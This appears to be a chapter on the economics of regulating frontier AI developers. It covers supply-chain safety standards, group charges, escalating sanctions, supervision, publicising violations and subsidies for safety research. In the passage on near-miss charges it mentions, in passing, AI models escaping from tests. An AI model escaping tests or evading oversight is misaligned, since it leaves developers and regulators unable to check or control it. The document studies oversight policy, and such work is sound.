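The deterrence formula applies to one company at a time, but several companies often work on an AI product. For example, one company trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for hospitals or banks. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory to study which of these companies a safety standard should cover. They found that a weak standard for the specialist alone can make the product less safe.

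In their model, the regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue. The developer chooses how safe to make the AI model, and the specialist decides whether to make it safer still. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue rises with the final level of safety. Each company's cost rises with the square of its own improvement, so doubling an improvement quadruples its cost.

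Let *x* be the level of safety the developer reaches and *y* the final level. In the simplest version, with an equal split, the developer's profit is *y*/2 − *x*², and the specialist's is *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)². The outcomes under three sets of rules are:

| Rule | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
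| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from the 0.50 that the companies were already reaching. The developer now knows that the specialist has to reach 0.49 even if it receives a model with no safety work, so the developer stops investing in safety and earns more. The specialist does all the safety work, stops at the minimum and barely makes a profit.

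An even weaker standard can do more damage. With the same numbers, a minimum of 0.38 also leads the developer to stop investing, and the final level drops to 0.38. Below 0.375, the developer is better off continuing to invest, so the standard has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version some weak standard always backfires, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue. They find the same effect in simulations where companies also choose how capable to make the product.

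Standards that apply to both companies can leave both better off. Each gains when the other invests more, but without a rule neither can rely on the other to do so. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. OpenAI's call for common standards has a similar logic, although it concerned rivals rather than a supplier and its customer.

These results depend on everyone obeying the standards and on customers paying for safety they can recognise. The companies also fix their revenue shares before either invests, so a specialist cannot offer the developer a larger share for a safer model.

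### When a safer model earns a higher fee

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a market where one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, and finds that a weak standard does not backfire. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies, which bear the cost if their chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

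The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and competes for customers. An agency keeps adding training until any more would cost more than it saved. Competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of each agency's gain is business taken from the others.

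However, the provider may spend too little. Suppose extra training would cost it $6 million and save ten agencies $1 million each. The training is worth doing because it saves $10 million in total. But if the provider can recover only half of those savings through fees, it gets $5 million, which is less than the training costs, so it does not go ahead. The agencies would be willing to pay more collectively, but each negotiates separately.

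A minimum standard for the agencies has no effect if they already exceed it. A higher one raises safety, and the provider spends at least as much as before. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simplified costs and lack of an explicit model of competition and bargaining. The timing of the negotiations probably matters, because Tsoy's agencies agree their fees after seeing how safe the model is, so a provider that saves them the expense of meeting the standard can charge for it.

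Tsoy also compares fines with subsidies. Higher fines for accidents increase safety spending but cut profits, so firms may adopt AI more slowly. Subsidies raise both spending and profits, but the government has to pay for them, and they work only if they reach the right company. If the agencies add their own training, subsidising that training makes the product safer. If they rely entirely on the provider, the subsidy should go to the provider.

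Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, similar agencies and a single provider, and excludes catastrophic risks. Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies. Laufer and colleagues' result is still a reason for caution about laws that cover only the businesses that adapt AI. The main frontier laws avoid this problem by regulating the original developer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Microsoft helped fund, argues for sharing duties along the supply chain, because developers know their models' weaknesses and the businesses using them know what the models will do.

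### Charging the whole group

Sometimes officials can measure the total harm but cannot tell who caused it. Fertiliser from many farms may wash into one lake, for instance. The economist Kathleen Segerson (1988), in *Uncertainty and incentives for nonpoint pollution control*, proposed basing every polluter's payment on the total. In a common version, each firm pays

*T* = *t* × (*X* − *X\**)

when total pollution *X* is above the target *X\**, and nothing otherwise. The rate *t* is the damage done by one extra unit. In the original version, according to Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, firms also receive a payment when pollution falls below the target.

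Suppose three farms may release 30 tons of pollution between them, and each ton above that limit does $1,000 of damage. Two farms release 10 tons each and the third releases 14. The total is four tons over the limit, so each farm pays $4,000, and officials don't need to know which farm was responsible. The third farm will release the extra four tons only if they are worth more to it than $4,000, which equals the damage they do.

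But the two careful farms also pay $4,000 each, and the government collects $12,000 for $4,000 of damage. Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2021), in *Is the "average Pigouvian tax" robust to the size of the group*, doubt that such collective penalties would be politically feasible. They tested a milder version that divides the rate by the number of firms. Each farm would then pay about $1,333, and the total would match the damage. But a farm acting alone would pollute more whenever four extra tons were worth over $1,333 to it, so this version depends on the farms cooperating.

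Sarr and colleagues had 160 students play polluters in groups of four or eight, and let them talk every four rounds. Students in groups of four chose the best level for society 79% of the time, compared with 60% in groups of eight. In another version, the researchers reduced the loss to a player who cooperated while the others did not, and groups of eight chose the best level 85% of the time. Frontier developers are few enough to cooperate, but one that is careful while the others are not could lose a great deal.

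Earlier experiments tested schemes of Segerson's type. Spraggon (1998), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards*, found that some of these schemes could bring a group's total to the target. But Spraggon's later *Exogenous Targeting Instruments under Differing Information Conditions* notes that individual members still did not make the best choices for society. *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents* reported that groups whose members differed from one another, as AI developers do, could still hit the target, but with substantial inefficiency and inequality.

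A large fixed penalty for every member is simpler but less reliable. A farm that expects the others to exceed the target will pay the penalty whatever it does, so it has no reason to cut back. Segerson and Wu note that such penalties have performed poorly in laboratory experiments. They propose that the government first let the farms try to meet the target voluntarily and impose the charge only if they fail. The threat alone can be enough, but some farms may leave the work to others unless the charge also covers the period in which the group failed. The government attached no such threat to the promises AI developers made to the White House.

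Group charges work poorly for rare catastrophes. Firms can adjust to a yearly bill based on the pollution in a lake, but a charge for catastrophic harm might be zero for decades and then exceed everything the industry owns. A careful developer could go bankrupt because of a rival it had no power to stop. Investigators may also be able to trace an AI catastrophe to one company, as they traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI, in which case there is no need to charge the others.

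If a government based the charge on near misses instead, such as the number of times models escape from tests, developers would save money by not reporting them, and most of these reports come from developers. The charge is better suited to frequent harms that nobody can trace to a particular developer. Officials might be able to estimate how many scam emails AI helped write, for instance, without knowing whose model was used for each one.

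### Escalating sanctions

Penalties can also depend on how a company responds. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators usually begin with persuasion. If that fails, they would send a warning, then impose a fine, then bring criminal charges, and finally suspend or revoke the company's licence. A company that corrects the problem would face milder treatment again. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the steps as a pyramid because they expected regulators to settle most cases near the bottom.

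Persuasion takes few resources, and a company that intends to comply may resent being treated as a criminal. But persuasion works better when both sides know the regulator can impose harsher measures. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the industry body's critical letters achieved little until the federal regulator closed the plant. The EU's powers over AI models escalate in similar steps, but SB 53 lets California impose only fines.

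The approach needs time, which an AI regulator may not have. If each step takes six months and a developer releases a model every three months, the regulator will be sending warnings about a model the developer has already replaced. Developers may also learn how many warnings they can ignore. For the most dangerous violations, officials need to be able to skip the early steps, because a single violation could cause severe harm.

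### Supervisors with access to the company

*Supervision* means continuing oversight by officials who can see inside a firm and require changes. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, traces it to banking, where supervisors read internal documents, question staff at all levels and review new products before they go on sale. They also have discretion to offer informal advice, require a change or delay a launch when they see something worrying, without waiting for a new rule.

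Wills proposes that the law ban certain AI activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. The developer would then report regularly on its work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might mainly spread good practice from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

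Supervision makes officials more likely to discover a violation, so smaller fines can deter it. If they would catch a firm that skipped the $50 million safeguard half the time, any fine above $100 million would be enough. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, supervisors could also have asked it what its framework required, instead of leaving outsiders to argue about the wording afterwards. Wills adds that supervisors could learn about abilities a developer has not announced and see how it uses AI internally. A regulator that examines only released products would miss both.

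Lawmakers also have to decide which companies to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for selecting companies, for example by their yearly spending on AI research, rather than selecting models by the computation used to train them. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini, a fairly small model, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in that year's California bill. Regulating the company also covers dangers that aren't specific to one model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not take a position on what the law should require of the companies selected.

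One objection is capture, in which officials come to favour the companies they oversee. AI developers can pay far more than a government, so a supervisor may hope to work for a developer later. Daily contact can also lead supervisors to adopt the company's view of what is reasonable. Because supervisors promise to keep company information confidential, the public may not notice that this has happened. Governments can move supervisors between companies every few years, make them wait before joining the industry, and have a second team review their work. Ayres and Braithwaite suggested giving public-interest groups access to the regulator's information and a seat in its negotiations, though this would be hard to arrange where the information includes a model's weaknesses.

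A second objection is that supervisors may use their discretion unfairly. A government could delay a company's model because it disliked the company's politics, and call the delay a safety decision. Giving companies a right to written reasons and a quick court appeal would help. But the more tightly the law limits supervisors, the less they can adapt to new technology, and that ability was the main reason for giving them discretion. Wills also warns that companies may not know how to comply, that the supervisors' mandate may spread to less serious problems, and that hackers may target the information supervisors collect.

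Wills thinks these objections call for careful design but do not defeat the proposal. The longer article behind it, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal is important enough to justify the risks of discretion. Frontier AI plausibly meets this test, since officials have so far learned little from written plans and outside audits about whether safeguards are adequate. It is less clear that governments can hire enough skilled supervisors.

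Supervisors who focus on individual companies can also miss dangers the companies create together. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics faulted bank supervisors for missing such dangers. AI supervisors would need to compare developers as well as inspect each one, for instance to check whether several were relaxing their safeguards in response to one another.

### Publicising violations

A regulator with few inspectors can increase the effect of each case by publicising it. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety rules, began sending local newspapers and trade publications a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty above a set amount. The threshold was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. OSHA did not announce the thresholds, so employers could not aim for a penalty just below one.

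This allowed the economist Matthew Johnson, in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), to compare similar cases. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first was likely to get a press release. In later inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, inspectors found 73% fewer violations near a publicised workplace. By comparison, other research found that an OSHA inspection cuts later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

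Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40, so the exact number is uncertain, but both figures are large. Serious injuries fell as well. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports smaller effects up to 50 kilometres away. It also quotes Johnson as saying that company lawyers told a former OSHA director their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

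The improvement appeared only where unions were strong. Johnson argues that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions only if they have enough bargaining power to make the employer listen. AI companies have few unions, but their researchers are scarce and can easily find work at a rival, which may give them similar power. But extra publicity might have less effect in AI, because leading developers are already constantly in the news.

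OSHA's inspectors verified the violations before the agency published them, whereas New York City's hiring law relies on employers to publish their own bad results. An AI regulator that wanted to copy OSHA would first need enough access to establish what had happened.

### Paying for safety

Governments can also reward companies for being careful. Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that rewards are more realistic than new duties while American politicians see AI as a race with China. One proposal is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged companies to develop treatments for rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades. Drug companies already had money, so the credit mainly changed how they spent it.

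Arbel thinks AI companies have the same problem. OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to a safety team but, by Arbel's account, gave the team only 1% to 2%. A credit could influence a research director deciding where to assign the next group of engineers.

Other rewards would work through customers. Buyers of AI systems with a safety certificate could get a tax credit, perhaps 10% of what they spend. The government could give careful developers priority in its purchasing. Both rewards would reach foreign companies that want American customers, just as tax credits for efficient appliances led Korean manufacturers to redesign their products.

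Prestige may help too. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for safety research and cites an OSHA scheme whose members can fly a special flag and have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But safe workplaces may be the ones that join, so the lower rates don't show that the flag prevents injuries. The chemical industry's Responsible Care scheme also looked good based on its totals, but not when researchers compared its members with similar firms.

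The greatest danger of subsidizing safety research is that the government pays for paperwork. Arbel concedes that safety research is hard to distinguish from work that makes models more capable, and many safety scores rise anyway as models improve. But Arbel doubts that companies would risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to misuse a modest subsidy, and would add audits to catch those that did.

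However, a company can exploit the credit without an elaborate scheme, by claiming it for work it would have done anyway. Suppose the government refunds 20% of safety spending. A developer claims $500 million, of which $400 million is existing work under a new label. The government pays $100 million and gets $100 million of new safety work, so each new dollar of safety work costs the public a dollar instead of 20 cents. Paying only for spending above the previous year's level would reduce this waste, though the company could still relabel a little more each year.

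A version of the deterrence formula shows when a reward works. Let *R* be the reward, *q* the chance that a careful company gets it, and *s* the chance that a careless company with good paperwork gets it. The reward makes a safeguard worthwhile if (*q* − *s*) × *R* exceeds the safeguard's cost. Suppose a government contract is worth $100 million in profit and the safeguard costs $50 million. If certifiers approve 95% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones, being careful adds only $35 million to the expected reward, so the developer does better to rely on its paperwork. If they approve just 20% of careless ones, being careful adds $75 million. A larger reward can make up for poor checking, but much of the money will still go to careless companies.

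A *safe harbour* is another kind of reward, in which the law protects a company from some penalties or lawsuits if it follows an approved method. It costs the government little and lets companies know what they have to do. The EU offers a limited version by presuming that a developer complies if it follows an official technical standard.

A safe harbour that gave complete protection from liability would remove the reason to do more than the approved method requires. Suppose a developer following the method finds a fault it doesn't cover. Fixing the fault would cost $10 million and save $30 million in expected damages. The developer would fix it without a safe harbour, but with one it would save nothing by doing so. Approved methods also go out of date, and companies that benefit from them will resist changes.

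Developers who comply can be given partial protection from liability. Arbel suggests that good practices that rewards encourage could become a benchmark for "reasonable care" in negligence cases. A court could then treat following the approved method as evidence that the developer was careful, but let victims show that the developer knew the method was not enough.
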